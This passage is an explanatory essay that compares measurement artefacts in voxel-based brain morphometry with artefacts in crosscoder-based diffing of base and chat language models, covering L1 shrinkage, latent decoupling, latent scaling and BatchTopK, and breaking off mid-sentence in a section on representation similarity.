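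Visual inspection catches large errors, such as a vein labelled as grey matter, but a shift of a few percent along a blurred border is almost impossible to see. Even trained raters working on high-contrast maps disagreed about 17 percent of the voxels in the left caudate and 33 percent in the left subthalamic nucleus, a much smaller structure. Automatic image-quality checks don't solve this problem either, since every scan that Broessner and colleagues analysed had passed one.

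## Concepts wrongly credited to chat training

Even a perfect warp does not remove segmentation errors. Similarly, the crosscoders that researchers use to compare language models can assign a shared concept to only one model, even when the two models share coordinates. In one crosscoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B, about two thirds of the concepts that seemed to exist only in the chat model were also present in the base model.

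### One dictionary for two models

To train a crosscoder, researchers feed the same text to both models and record the residual stream at the same layer in each. If $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$ are the two activation vectors, latent $j$ has a single activity that depends on both:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big).$$

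ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the vectors $e_j$ detect the concept. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own directions:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}} .$$

A latent is therefore active for both models or for neither, but its direction can differ between them in angle and length. If only the chat model has a concept, the latent's direction for the base model is useless, and training should shrink it to zero.

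In the original design, training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty:

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 + \mu\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

The last term is the L1 penalty, and $\mu$ sets its strength. It keeps most latents at zero on any given input.

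After training, researchers sort the latents by the relative norm difference, which compares the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

A latent with no base direction has a value of 1, one with no chat direction has a value of 0, and one whose two directions are equally long has a value of 0.5. Latents usually count as chat-only at 0.9 or above, base-only at 0.1 or below, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent therefore has a base direction at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

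Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups, two of which were specific to one model and contained between four and five thousand latents each. The researchers took the model-specific latents to indicate what Claude had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. For example, some of the base-only latents represented conversations with an assistant that behaved unlike Claude.

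Lindsey and colleagues presented these results as preliminary. The examples were hand-picked, and most of the model-specific latents had no immediately clear meaning. The shared latents nearly always had similar directions in both models, but in a few thousand cases the two directions were barely correlated or opposed. They suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

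### A penalty that erases weak directions

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* that the L1 penalty creates much of the separation between shared, base-only and chat-only latents, which can look like an effect of fine-tuning. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on activations from halfway through Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It had 53,569 shared latents, 1,437 base-only ones and 3,176 chat-only ones, and relatively few of the chat-only latents were interpretable. A concept that the base model lacks should get a base direction of zero length, but finding such a direction doesn't prove that the concept is missing from the base model.

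A simplified case shows why. Suppose that a latent's activity is 1 whenever a concept occurs, and that the concept has strength $c$ in one of the models. If $r$ is the length of that model's direction, the latent contributes

$$(c-r)^2+\mu r$$

to the loss. This is smallest at $r = c-\mu/2$, or at zero if $c$ is below $\mu/2$. Take $\mu=0.4$, a strength of 1 in the chat model and a strength of 0.3 in the base model. The directions then have lengths of 0.8 and 0.1, so $\Delta$ is 0.94 and the latent counts as chat-only, although the base model has the concept at 30 percent of the chat model's strength. At a strength of 0.2 or less, the base direction disappears altogether. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The part of the concept that the crosscoder fails to rebuild stays in the base model's reconstruction error.

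The form of the penalty affects whether the base direction shrinks to zero. One option is to treat the two directions as one long vector and penalise its length, $\sqrt{\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}$. Once the base direction is much shorter than the chat direction, shortening it further hardly changes this length, so there is little pressure to shrink it all the way to zero. Penalising the sum of the two lengths keeps the pressure constant as the base direction shrinks. Lindsey and colleagues considered both versions and suggested that the single length may be better when finding model-specific features is unimportant. The sum makes model-specific latents stand out, but it also produces false ones.

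### One concept in two entries

The L1 penalty is also indifferent between one shared latent and two separate ones. Suppose that both models have a concept with activity $\alpha$. A shared latent costs

$$\alpha\big(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active on the same inputs can replace the shared latent without changing the reconstruction. Their sparsity penalties, $\alpha\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert$ and $\alpha\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert$, add up to the penalty for the shared latent. Minder and colleagues call the result latent decoupling. The chat-only latent looks like a new concept, although the base model expresses the same concept through other latents.

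Using two entries can even save space in the dictionary when the models use a concept on overlapping but different inputs. For example, both models might represent apology when they read a letter of regret, while only the chat model does so when it is about to refuse a request and only the base model does so when it reads film dialogue. An accurate description needs three latents, one for the shared uses and one for each model's own. A base-only and a chat-only latent give the same loss with one fewer entry, but they hide the overlap.

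Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Decoupling therefore does occur, but these pairs can account for only a small share of the 3,176 chat-only latents. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts, and in some they were almost never active together. Those pairs reflect a real difference in when a concept is active in each model, though the concept is not new.

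### Measuring a latent in each model

Minder and colleagues needed a measure that does not rely on the lengths of the learned directions. Their method, latent scaling, takes a latent's chat direction $d$ and asks how much of it the activations of each model contain. For target vectors $y_i$, it finds the factor $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert \beta f(x_i)\,d - y_i\rVert^2 .$$

Expanding the square gives $\beta^2\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i f(x_i)^2 - 2\beta\sum_i f(x_i)\,(d\cdot y_i)$ plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero leads to

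$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,(d\cdot y_i)}{\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i f(x_i)^2}.$$

They compute $\beta$ for both models and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

The choice of target determines which artefact the ratio detects. The error ratio's target is what remains of the activations after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. A high value means the base model contains the concept but the crosscoder has left it out, as in complete shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio's target is the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high value means other latents already supply the concept to the base model, as in decoupling. A chat-only latent passes if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

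Here is an invented latent active on three inputs. Its chat direction has length 1, and each entry is the amount of that direction in the target.

| Quantity | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of the latent | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Chat activations, after other latents | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Base activations, after other latents | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Chat reconstruction | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
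| Base reconstruction | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The squared activities sum to 14. In the third row, $3\times1.2+2\times0.6+1\times0.4=5.2$, so the error ratio is $5.2/14\approx0.37$, which fails. The reconstruction ratio of 0.10 passes, so this latent shows shrinkage, not decoupling.

Minder and colleagues count 2,132 of the 3,176 apparent chat-only latents in Gemma, or 67 percent, as false because of a ratio above 0.6. They plot the latents that passed the stricter test, which applied a threshold to each ratio, but do not give their number. At most 31 percent can have passed, since only 982 latents had both ratios below 0.6. Of these, 201 had both below 0.4, and 13 had both below 0.2. A much smaller crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same two models showed the same problems, with higher error ratios among its 265 chat-only latents.

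A ratio of 0.37 is ambiguous because $\beta$ depends on both strength and frequency. The base model may represent the concept at 37 percent strength every time or at full strength 37 percent of the time, and the thresholds do not distinguish these cases.

Latent scaling also raises the problem of matching coordinates again, because it tests the base model for the chat model's direction. If a concept's direction has rotated by an angle $\theta$ between the two models, the error ratio is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. A rotation of ten degrees makes almost no difference, but one of more than 78 degrees would put the ratio below 0.2 even if the base model had the concept at full strength. Such large rotations are probably rare in Gemma, since 90 percent of the shared latents in the L1 crosscoder had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions. The few thousand badly aligned latents in Claude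 3 Sonnet are a reason not to rule them out in other models.

### Choosing latents without penalising their length

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with a different way of limiting active latents, BatchTopK. It has no penalty on length. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it ranks every latent on every input by

$$f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big),$$

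keeps the $nk$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. With $k=100$, an input has 100 active latents on average. Once a latent is among them, a weak base direction costs nothing, so training has no reason to erase it. Splitting a shared concept in two now has a cost as well, because it takes up two of the available places on inputs where both models use the concept.

The new crosscoder had only 134 latents classed as chat-only in Gemma, one of them wrongly. The researchers repeated the comparison on other models, including a version of Gemma with further medical training and a version of Qwen with further training in reasoning.

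| Models compared | Apparently new, L1 | Of these, false | Apparently new, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after reasoning training | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

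The share of concepts wrongly credited to fine-tuning was largest when the fine-tuning was narrowest. If training adds few new concepts, nearly all the concepts that look new are likely to be artefacts.

In the medical comparison, latent scaling found 13 latents with both ratios below 0.2, all of which the length criterion missed. The zeros in the BatchTopK columns therefore do not show that medical training added nothing. In the main Gemma comparison, latent scaling found 301 such latents, more than twice the 134 that count as chat-only by length. Length is a better guide with BatchTopK, where $\Delta$ has correlations of 0.73 and 0.87 with the two ratios, but the old cut-off of 0.9 now seems too strict.

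Some of this strictness comes from the selection rule. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so the rule favors it over a chat-only latent that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no more genuine chat-only latents.

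Apart from sparsity, the lengths are also distorted because activations are generally larger in the chat model than in the base model. This lengthens the chat directions and shifts the whole distribution of $\Delta$ to the right. If a concept is the same in both models but all chat activations are 25 percent larger, $\Delta$ is 0.6 instead of 0.5, which is at the edge of the shared range. Rescaling each model's activations to the same average size before training should remove most of this shift. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the layers of a single model.

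### Adding latents to the base model

A latent can pass both thresholds and still be unrelated to the chat model's behaviour. To check, Minder and colleagues added the chat directions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They then compared the resulting next-word predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. If adding some latents lowers the divergence, those latents account for part of the difference between the models.

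They ran this on 512 conversations, using the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$ in each crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the higher $\Delta$ closed 50 percent of the gap at the start of replies, where the models differ most, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher $\Delta$ did no better than the other half. But when the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling, the top half did almost as well as the top half in BatchTopK. This is good evidence that latent scaling ranks latents well, but not that the exact thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 are right, since each half contains about 1,600 latents.

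With all latents included, both crosscoders closed about 78 percent of the gap at the start of replies and 59 percent over whole replies. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured as much about the difference as the BatchTopK one and only sorted it badly. Both also missed a good deal, since over whole replies the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did.

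The chat-only latents from BatchTopK were mostly easy to interpret. One is active when the user states something false, and another when the user asks about the model's own feelings. Adding a latent for harmful requests to a question about cheese-making caused the chat model to decline at first, citing safety precautions, and then give some general information. About 40 percent of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

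None of this shows that chat training created the concepts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. Latents can also score well on the test partly because they match the two models' coordinates. The chat model's later layers are adapted to chat activations, so if fine-tuning had merely rotated some features, base activations would give worse predictions, and any latent that corrected for the rotation would seem to matter. Fitting a rotation to the base activations before adding any latents would show how much of the gap in predictions comes from the rotation.

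### Crosscoders after BatchTopK

Later work has reduced some of these errors but run into others. The same team's post *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* questions whether crosscoders are the best tool. Because a shared latent helps reconstruct both models' activations with one dictionary entry, a model-specific latent has to be unusually useful to be learned. This favours concepts that occur often, and subtle differences get lost. In line with this, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings.

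The post's alternative is a sparse autoencoder trained on the chat activations minus the base activations. Its reconstruction closed 88 percent of the gap in predictions, compared with 60 percent for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82 percent, so the advantage doesn't come from a larger dictionary. But subtraction also picks up small rotations, so the 88 percent may partly reflect drift in coordinates as well as real changes in behaviour.

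Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model in advance, so that a latent in one model's part cannot contribute to the other model's reconstruction. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two simulated models. The reserved parts recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but generally also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that ended up in a reserved part. They consider the extra false positives worth accepting in safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

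In this design, the researchers set the length to zero themselves, so it is no evidence that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore test exclusivity by fitting a linear map between the two models, using it to transfer a latent's direction to the second model, and adding that direction to the second model's activations. A language model then judges whether the two models' behaviour changes in the same way. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model, they found a Qwen latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Adding it made Qwen give propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square, and subtracting it made the answers more truthful. The transferred direction had almost no effect on Llama.

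That is convincing evidence of a difference in behaviour, but it concerns one of the best examples. Most of the latents in the reserved parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference. A latent for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only two of three training runs, so even a striking finding can depend on the random start. Jiralerspong and Bricken call a latent exclusive only in the sense that a linear map finds no matching direction in the other model, so Llama may well know about the Party's positions. In early tests on base and fine-tuned models, they found that the two models' exclusive latents resembled each other, a known problem called "mirror features" that looks much like decoupling.

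Narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model one false fact, tends to produce the opposite error. According to *Delta-Crosscoder*, the real change is so rare and so small that shared concepts take all the available places, even with BatchTopK. Its remedy is an extra term in the loss,

$$\Big\lVert \big(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{j\in N} f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\rVert^2 ,$$

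where ft stands for the fine-tuned model and $N$ is the 80 percent of the dictionary set aside for differences. Shared latents cannot help with this term. The training text includes replies from both models to ordinary prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more frequent.

The paper tests the method on ten models with planted changes. In each model, it adds or subtracts the directions of the three latents with the most extreme relative lengths. These latents reliably produced or suppressed the planted behaviour, while those from earlier crosscoders had weaker effects. The method therefore seems to miss fewer real changes, but testing only the top three latents reveals little about how many of the other latents are false.

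Researchers also use crosscoders across the layers or training history of a single model, where lengths may be just as misleading. *fmxcoders* reports that latents have directions of similar length in many layers, although only one or two layers drive each latent, so the lengths make latents look more widely shared than they are. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) follows concepts across snapshots of a model in training. In a study of this kind, an L1 penalty could erase a concept from early snapshots where it is still weak, making it seem to appear later than it did.

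### Tissue classes and learned concepts

Complete shrinkage is much like rounding a small fraction of tissue down to zero. A program that gives each voxel a single label can count a voxel that is 45 percent grey matter as having none, and the L1 penalty can make a concept that the base model has at 20 percent strength appear absent from it. Both errors make a difference of degree look like a difference between presence and absence. Both can be remedied by estimating a fraction instead of assigning a label, as latent scaling does for the crosscoder's concepts.

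Decoupling would be like a program having two names for grey matter, one used mainly for patients and the other mainly for healthy people, so that each group seemed to lack a tissue the other has. This analogy is looser because VBM software uses the same few tissue classes for everyone. The closest equivalent is using separate prior maps for patients and controls, but this shifts the border of a tissue class rather than splitting the class in two.

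The parallel fails where it depends on knowing the right labels. Anatomists agreed on what grey matter is long before segmentation software existed, and a trained rater can check the software's output by outlining the putamen by hand. But nobody has a list of the concepts in Gemma. A crosscoder learns its classes from the same two models it compares, so the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents partly determine which concepts can be counted. When Minder and colleagues call a latent false, they mean only that it fails a threshold they chose.

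These artefacts are easier to correct in networks than in brains, because a model's activations are available exactly and the L1 penalty affects only how they are described. Minder and colleagues could therefore correct most of the false labels by reanalysing the same models, while Lorio and colleagues needed a different kind of scan.

Researchers can also plant a change in a model and see whether a method finds it, as *Delta-Crosscoder* does. This is a good way to detect missed concepts, but it is less useful for counting false ones because fine-tuning may also change things the researchers didn't plant.

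## Folding and surface area that appear as grey matter volume

If the warp and the tissue labels are both correct and VBM shows 10 percent more grey matter in one group, the cortex in that group may be thicker, or more of it may be folded into the same space. These two anatomical differences can produce the same map.

### Two ways to gain 10 percent

The cortex is a folded sheet, so its volume is roughly its surface area times its thickness:

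$$V \approx A \times T .$$

A patch of cortex 2.5 millimetres thick with an area of 100 square millimetres holds 250 cubic millimetres of grey matter. If extra folding adds 10 percent more surface to the same region, the volume rises to $110 \times 2.5 = 275$. If the cortex is 10 percent thicker instead, the volume is also $100 \times 2.75 = 275$, so we can't tell from the volume alone which change has happened. Two changes can also cancel out, since a cortex 10 percent thinner with 11 percent more area still holds almost exactly 250 cubic millimetres. Long (2022) warns in *SPAMRI*, which describes a software toolbox, that a change in grey matter volume does not correspond to any single change in shape.

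Folding affects a VBM map because smoothing adds up the grey matter in a small ball around each voxel. The toolbox by Gaser and colleagues offers a measure of folding that fits this situation well, the surface ratio. It is the area of cortex inside a ball of radius $r$ divided by the area of a flat disk with the same radius. If the ratio is $\rho$, the ball contains roughly

$$\rho\,\pi r^2\,T$$

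of grey matter. A disk with a radius of 5.64 millimetres has an area of 100 square millimetres, so a flat sheet ($\rho = 1$) gives the 250 cubic millimetres of the example, and a ratio of 1.1 gives 275. Two brains with the same total area and the same thickness can therefore differ at a voxel because one of them packs more of its folds there.

Multiplying area by thickness only approximates volume where the cortex curves, because the outer surface is larger than the inner one at the top of a fold and smaller at the bottom. Winkler, Greve and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Analysis of Cortical Area and Thickness*, found local errors of up to 20 percent, in opposite directions at the top and bottom of folds. Their alternative joins each triangle on the inner surface to its partner on the outer surface, cuts the block between them into three tetrahedra and computes the volumes exactly. Over the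 whole cortex, the two methods differed by 1.4 percent. They also agreed closely on which people had more volume, except in a few regions where anatomy varies a lot, so the simple product is usually good enough for comparing groups.

### Folds that only some people have

When a fold exists in one brain but not in another, no warp can truly match the two. Suppose the template has a fold that a person's brain lacks. The program can bend that person's flat cortex into the shape of the fold, or it can leave a visible mismatch. If it bends the cortex, the images agree, but no point on the flat cortex really corresponds to the bottom of the fold. The position of the grey matter along the fold then depends on the penalty for distortion. A better algorithm could reduce the landmark errors that Pereira and colleagues measured, but it could not solve this problem.

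The paracingulate sulcus, a groove on the inner side of the frontal lobe, varies greatly in length between people. *Paracingulate sulcus morphology is associated with hallucinations in the human brain* compared people with schizophrenia who had hallucinations with others who did not. In the group with hallucinations, the cortex around this groove was less folded on a surface-based measure ($d$ = 0.45), and VBM showed more grey matter there.

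A reader who saw only the VBM result might infer thicker cortex or extra tissue, and probably wouldn't guess that the region had less folding. The formula above doesn't predict this result either, since less folding should mean less area and less volume. A missing groove may leave less room for fluid, so that grey matter fills more of the ball around each voxel, or the warp may handle short and long grooves differently. The VBM result is also fairly weak ($p$ = 0.036, after a correction that covered only one small region), so it may be due to chance.

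### Why volume mostly follows area

People differ much more in the area of their cortex than in its thickness. Among the 100 young adults whom Winkler and colleagues studied, the standard deviation was 9.9 percent of the average for area, 3.2 percent for thickness and 10.5 percent for volume. If area and thickness vary independently, the squares of these percentages should add up, at least approximately:

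$$\sqrt{9.9^2 + 3.2^2} \approx 10.4 .$$

That is very close to the measured 10.5 percent. Area contributes 98 of the 108 units under the square root, so it accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in volume. A map of volume differences between people therefore mostly shows differences in area.

*Cortical thickness or grey matter volume?* (2010) supports the assumption of independence. In 486 members of extended families, area and thickness were unrelated, and so were the genetic influences on each. Volume was more closely related to area than to thickness, whether it was measured voxel by voxel or from surfaces. The study recommends that researchers looking for genes measure area and thickness separately, because a gene that affects only one of them is harder to detect in a measure that combines both.

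Grey matter volume combines cortical thickness and surface area, so a change in thickness can be much harder to detect in volume than in thickness itself. Suppose a disease thins the cortex by 3.2 percent and doesn't change its area. That reduces thickness by one standard deviation but volume by only 0.3 standard deviations. The necessary sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a study of volume would need about eleven times as many people as a study of thickness. The difference would be smaller in a typical VBM study, which adjusts for head size and so removes some of the variation in area.

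Winkler and colleagues cite evidence that changes in grey matter volume within an adult mostly follow changes in cortical thickness. An apparent loss of grey matter is therefore more likely to be due to thinning in a study that follows people over time than in one that compares patients with controls.

### Thickness and volume in the same ageing brains

Hutton, Draganski and colleagues (2009), in *A comparison between voxel-based cortical thickness and voxel-based morphometry in normal aging*, measured cortical thickness and grey matter volume in 48 healthy adults aged 22 to 60. They used the same tissue labels and DARTEL warps for both, so any disagreement had to come from what they measured and how they processed it afterwards. To measure thickness, their program traces paths from the inner to the outer boundary of the cortex and gives each voxel the length of the path through it.

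Thickness needs different treatment from volume after the warp. If the program stretches a region, its volume in the template changes, but a cortex that was 2.5 millimetres thick in the person's head should keep that value. Hutton and colleagues modulated and smoothed the thickness map $T$, did the same to a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the cortex and 0 elsewhere, and divided one by the other:

$$\bar T = \frac{G * (T\,J)}{G * (M\,J)} .$$

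Here $J$ is the volume factor from the warp and $G\,*$ stands for smoothing. If the cortex is 2.5 millimetres thick throughout a region, the numerator is 2.5 times the denominator, so the result is 2.5 however much the warp has stretched the region.

The researchers then looked for decline with age in four frontal regions where earlier studies had consistently found it. The table gives the median $T$-score for the decline and the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average value in a region divided by the standard deviation of the statistical model's residuals.

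| Region | $T$-score, volume | $T$-score, thickness | Signal-to-noise, volume | Signal-to-noise, thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left middle frontal | 2.01 | 3.02 | 5.71 | 12.02 |
| Right middle frontal | 1.86 | 3.02 | 5.67 | 12.42 |
| Left superior frontal | 2.30 | 3.50 | 5.97 | 10.23 |
| Right superior frontal | 2.52 | 3.62 | 5.74 | 10.52 |

Thickness gave the clearer result in all four. For volume, the statistical model appeared to fit worst deep inside the folds, where a voxel's neighbourhood contains a large surface area that age, sex and head size do not predict. Head size explained a significant part of the variation in volume across much of the cortex, but none of the variation in thickness. Both findings are expected if volume includes surface area and thickness does not.

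At the strict threshold, however, volume showed a decline in four regions of the left hemisphere, including the inferior frontal and postcentral gyri, where thickness did not. At a looser threshold, the two maps looked much alike. The scans took only eight minutes and were noisier than those in many VBM studies, which Hutton and colleagues acknowledge may have put volume at a disadvantage. Both measures start from the same tissue labels, so a change in myelin that shifts the apparent border of the cortex would distort both.

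*Normal age-related brain morphometric changes* (2012) studied 216 healthy people aged 18 to 87 and found that thickness, area and volume all declined with age. In a sample with such a wide age range, it would be a mistake to attribute a loss of volume to thinning alone.

### Schizophrenia measured both ways

Voets, Hough and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence for abnormalities of cortical development in Adolescent-Onset Schizophrenia*, ran VBM and surface-based measurements on the same 25 adolescent patients and 25 healthy volunteers, but left four people out of the surface analysis because of poor scans. In 11 places, the patients had less grey matter on VBM and a thinner cortex on the surface measurements. In nine others, they had less grey matter on VBM but no significant thinning on the thickness map.

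The researchers then mapped those nine regions back onto each person's own scan and measured the surface area inside them. In all nine, the area was significantly smaller in the patients. The researchers took this as a sign that the patients' cortex had developed abnormally, an interpretation that a volume map alone could not support.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Voets and colleagues selected the nine regions because volume was lower and thickness apparently was not, so if volume is area times thickness, area almost had to be smaller. The patients also had smaller brains overall. Voets and colleagues write that all nine differences survived a correction for this, but in their table two have $p$-values of 0.06 and 0.14 after scaling for size. Only three would survive a standard correction for running nine tests.

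Their other analyses of area are less circular. Using standard anatomical regions, which do not depend on the VBM result, they found a smaller area in patients in ten regions. The left inferior temporal region, for example, averaged 3,900 square millimetres in patients and 4,600 in controls. These regions are too large to show whether the loss of area lies exactly where VBM found a loss of volume. A point-by-point measure of how far the surface had to stretch to fit the template showed no significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

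Folding can make separate patches of cortex look like a single region in a VBM map. One such cluster, near the left auditory cortex, became three patches when the researchers projected it onto the cortical surface. The patches lie apart on that surface, but folding brings them close together in the brain.

Larger samples support the claim about area, at least in general. *Cerebral cortical alterations in adolescent early-onset psychosis*, the largest study of its kind so far, found widespread reductions in thickness, area, volume and folding. The differences in area were on average 1.5 times as large as those in adults with schizophrenia. *Insula sub-regions across the psychosis spectrum* found a pattern like that in the nine regions. Volume was lower across much of the insula, a part of the cortex hidden beneath the temporal and frontal lobes, but only one cluster was significantly thinner.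 The paper suggests that differences in area may explain part of the gap between the volume and thickness results.

How much of a VBM difference do area, thickness and folding explain together? Palaniyappan and Liddle (2012), in *Differential effects of surface area, gyrification and cortical thickness*, asked this about 57 people with schizophrenia and 41 healthy controls. They took the regions where VBM had found a difference and applied a mediation analysis, which in its usual linear form divides the group difference in volume, $c$, into parts:

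$$c = c' + a_Tb_T + a_Ab_A + a_Gb_G .$$

Each $a$ is the difference between the groups in thickness, area or folding. Each $b$ is how much volume changes with that measure when the other measures and the group stay the same. $c'$ is the part of the group difference in volume that none of the three measures explains.

The contributions varied by region, and a large part of the difference remained unexplained. If VBM measured only area times thickness, and the surface measures had no errors, $c'$ should be close to zero. The remainder could therefore contain registration errors or mislabelled tissue. But noise in the surface measures would also increase it, because noisy measures explain less of the difference. Choosing regions where VBM showed a significant difference would increase it too, because chance is more likely to have enlarged the difference there. The result is good evidence that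 the surface measures do not fully account for VBM findings, but we cannot tell from it how much of the remainder is artefact.

### Reasons to keep VBM

Palaniyappan and Liddle advise researchers to use both VBM and surface measures. They suggest that VBM may be more sensitive for locating abnormal grey matter, while surface measures help explain what is abnormal about it. Hutton and colleagues also call the methods complementary, even though thickness did better in their own data. Voets and colleagues could tell patients from controls with 84 percent accuracy using either volume or thickness maps.

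VBM also covers the deep structures, which have no folded sheet for surface methods to measure. Surface methods have their own errors too. They must place two boundaries accurately, and Winkler and colleagues note that the inner one can be misplaced near the insula. Surface methods must also match people's folds to a common template, so a missing fold is still a problem when comparing single points.

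An earlier VBM study by Bodnar, Hovington and colleagues had linked lasting symptoms such as apathy and flattened emotion to two regions on the right side of the brain. In *Cortical Thinning in Temporo-Parietal Junction (TPJ)* (2014), they measured cortical thickness in 16 patients with these symptoms and 46 without. The cortex was thinner in both regions in the patients with symptoms, which makes thinning a plausible explanation for the VBM result. They also reported thinning in many other places, but ten of the 23 locations in their table have $t$-values below the study's stated cut-off of 2.64. This makes the new findings less convincing than the explanation of the two earlier ones.

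### Testing area and thickness together

A disease that damages the cortex, such as an infection or a tumour, may affect both its area and its thickness. *How do we measure thickness, area, and volume of the cerebral cortex?* acknowledges that this is a reason to measure volume, but argues that even then it is better to measure area and thickness separately and test them jointly.

Winkler and colleagues do this with a method called nonparametric combination. They first test area and thickness separately for a difference between the groups. Then they shuffle the group labels 1,000 times, using the same shuffle for both measures, and repeat the two tests each time. This gives a pair of $p$-values, $p_A$ and $p_T$, for the real data and for every shuffle. They combine each pair into one number,

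$$F = -2\,(\ln p_A + \ln p_T),$$

and check how often the shuffled data produce an $F$ as large as the real one. Because each shuffle keeps a person's area and thickness together, the test does not have to assume that the two are unrelated.

Suppose that area gives $p$ = 0.06 and thickness gives $p$ = 0.05. Neither result is convincing alone, but if the two measures are unrelated, the joint $p$-value is about 0.02. The joint test gives area and thickness equal weight, whereas variation in volume mostly reflects variation in area.

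The joint test can also detect opposite changes in area and thickness. Winkler and colleagues compared 41 young adults who had weighed 1,500 grams or less at birth with 59 who had been born at term. In the medial orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, the low-birth-weight group had a smaller area but a thicker cortex. The volume analysis showed no difference there because the two differences offset each other. The joint test detected the combination when the researchers tested for less area and more thickness. They had chosen this group partly because earlier studies had found such opposite changes, so the joint test's advantage over volume will usually be smaller.

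A significant joint result does not show which component differs. If thickness gives $p$ = 0.005 and area gives 0.5, the joint $p$-value is still about 0.02, although there is no evidence of a change in area. Researchers therefore also need the separate maps, which the same shuffles provide. The method can combine more than two measures, and Winkler and colleagues suggest adding folding or myelin. Myelin would be particularly useful where a brighter cortex might be mistaken for a thinner one, as long as researchers also report the result for each measure.

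## The same information taking up different amounts of a representation

Extra folding can look like thicker cortex on a VBM map, and comparisons of neural networks can mislead in a similar way. Two networks may hold the same information but get a low similarity score because one spreads it over more units or represents it with stronger activations.

### Two features with their shares exchanged

Suppose two networks compute the same two independent features, $a$ and $b$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. At some layer, network A has the activations $(3a, b)$ and network B has $(a, 3b)$. The component carrying $a$ has a variance of 9 in A and 1 in B, and the component carrying $b$ has a variance of 1 in A and 9 in B. A linear probe, which is a linear readout trained to predict a feature from activations, can recover both features perfectly from either network.

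For centred columns, the numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared covariances between the columns of one network and those of the other. Here two of these covariances are 3 and the rest are 0, so

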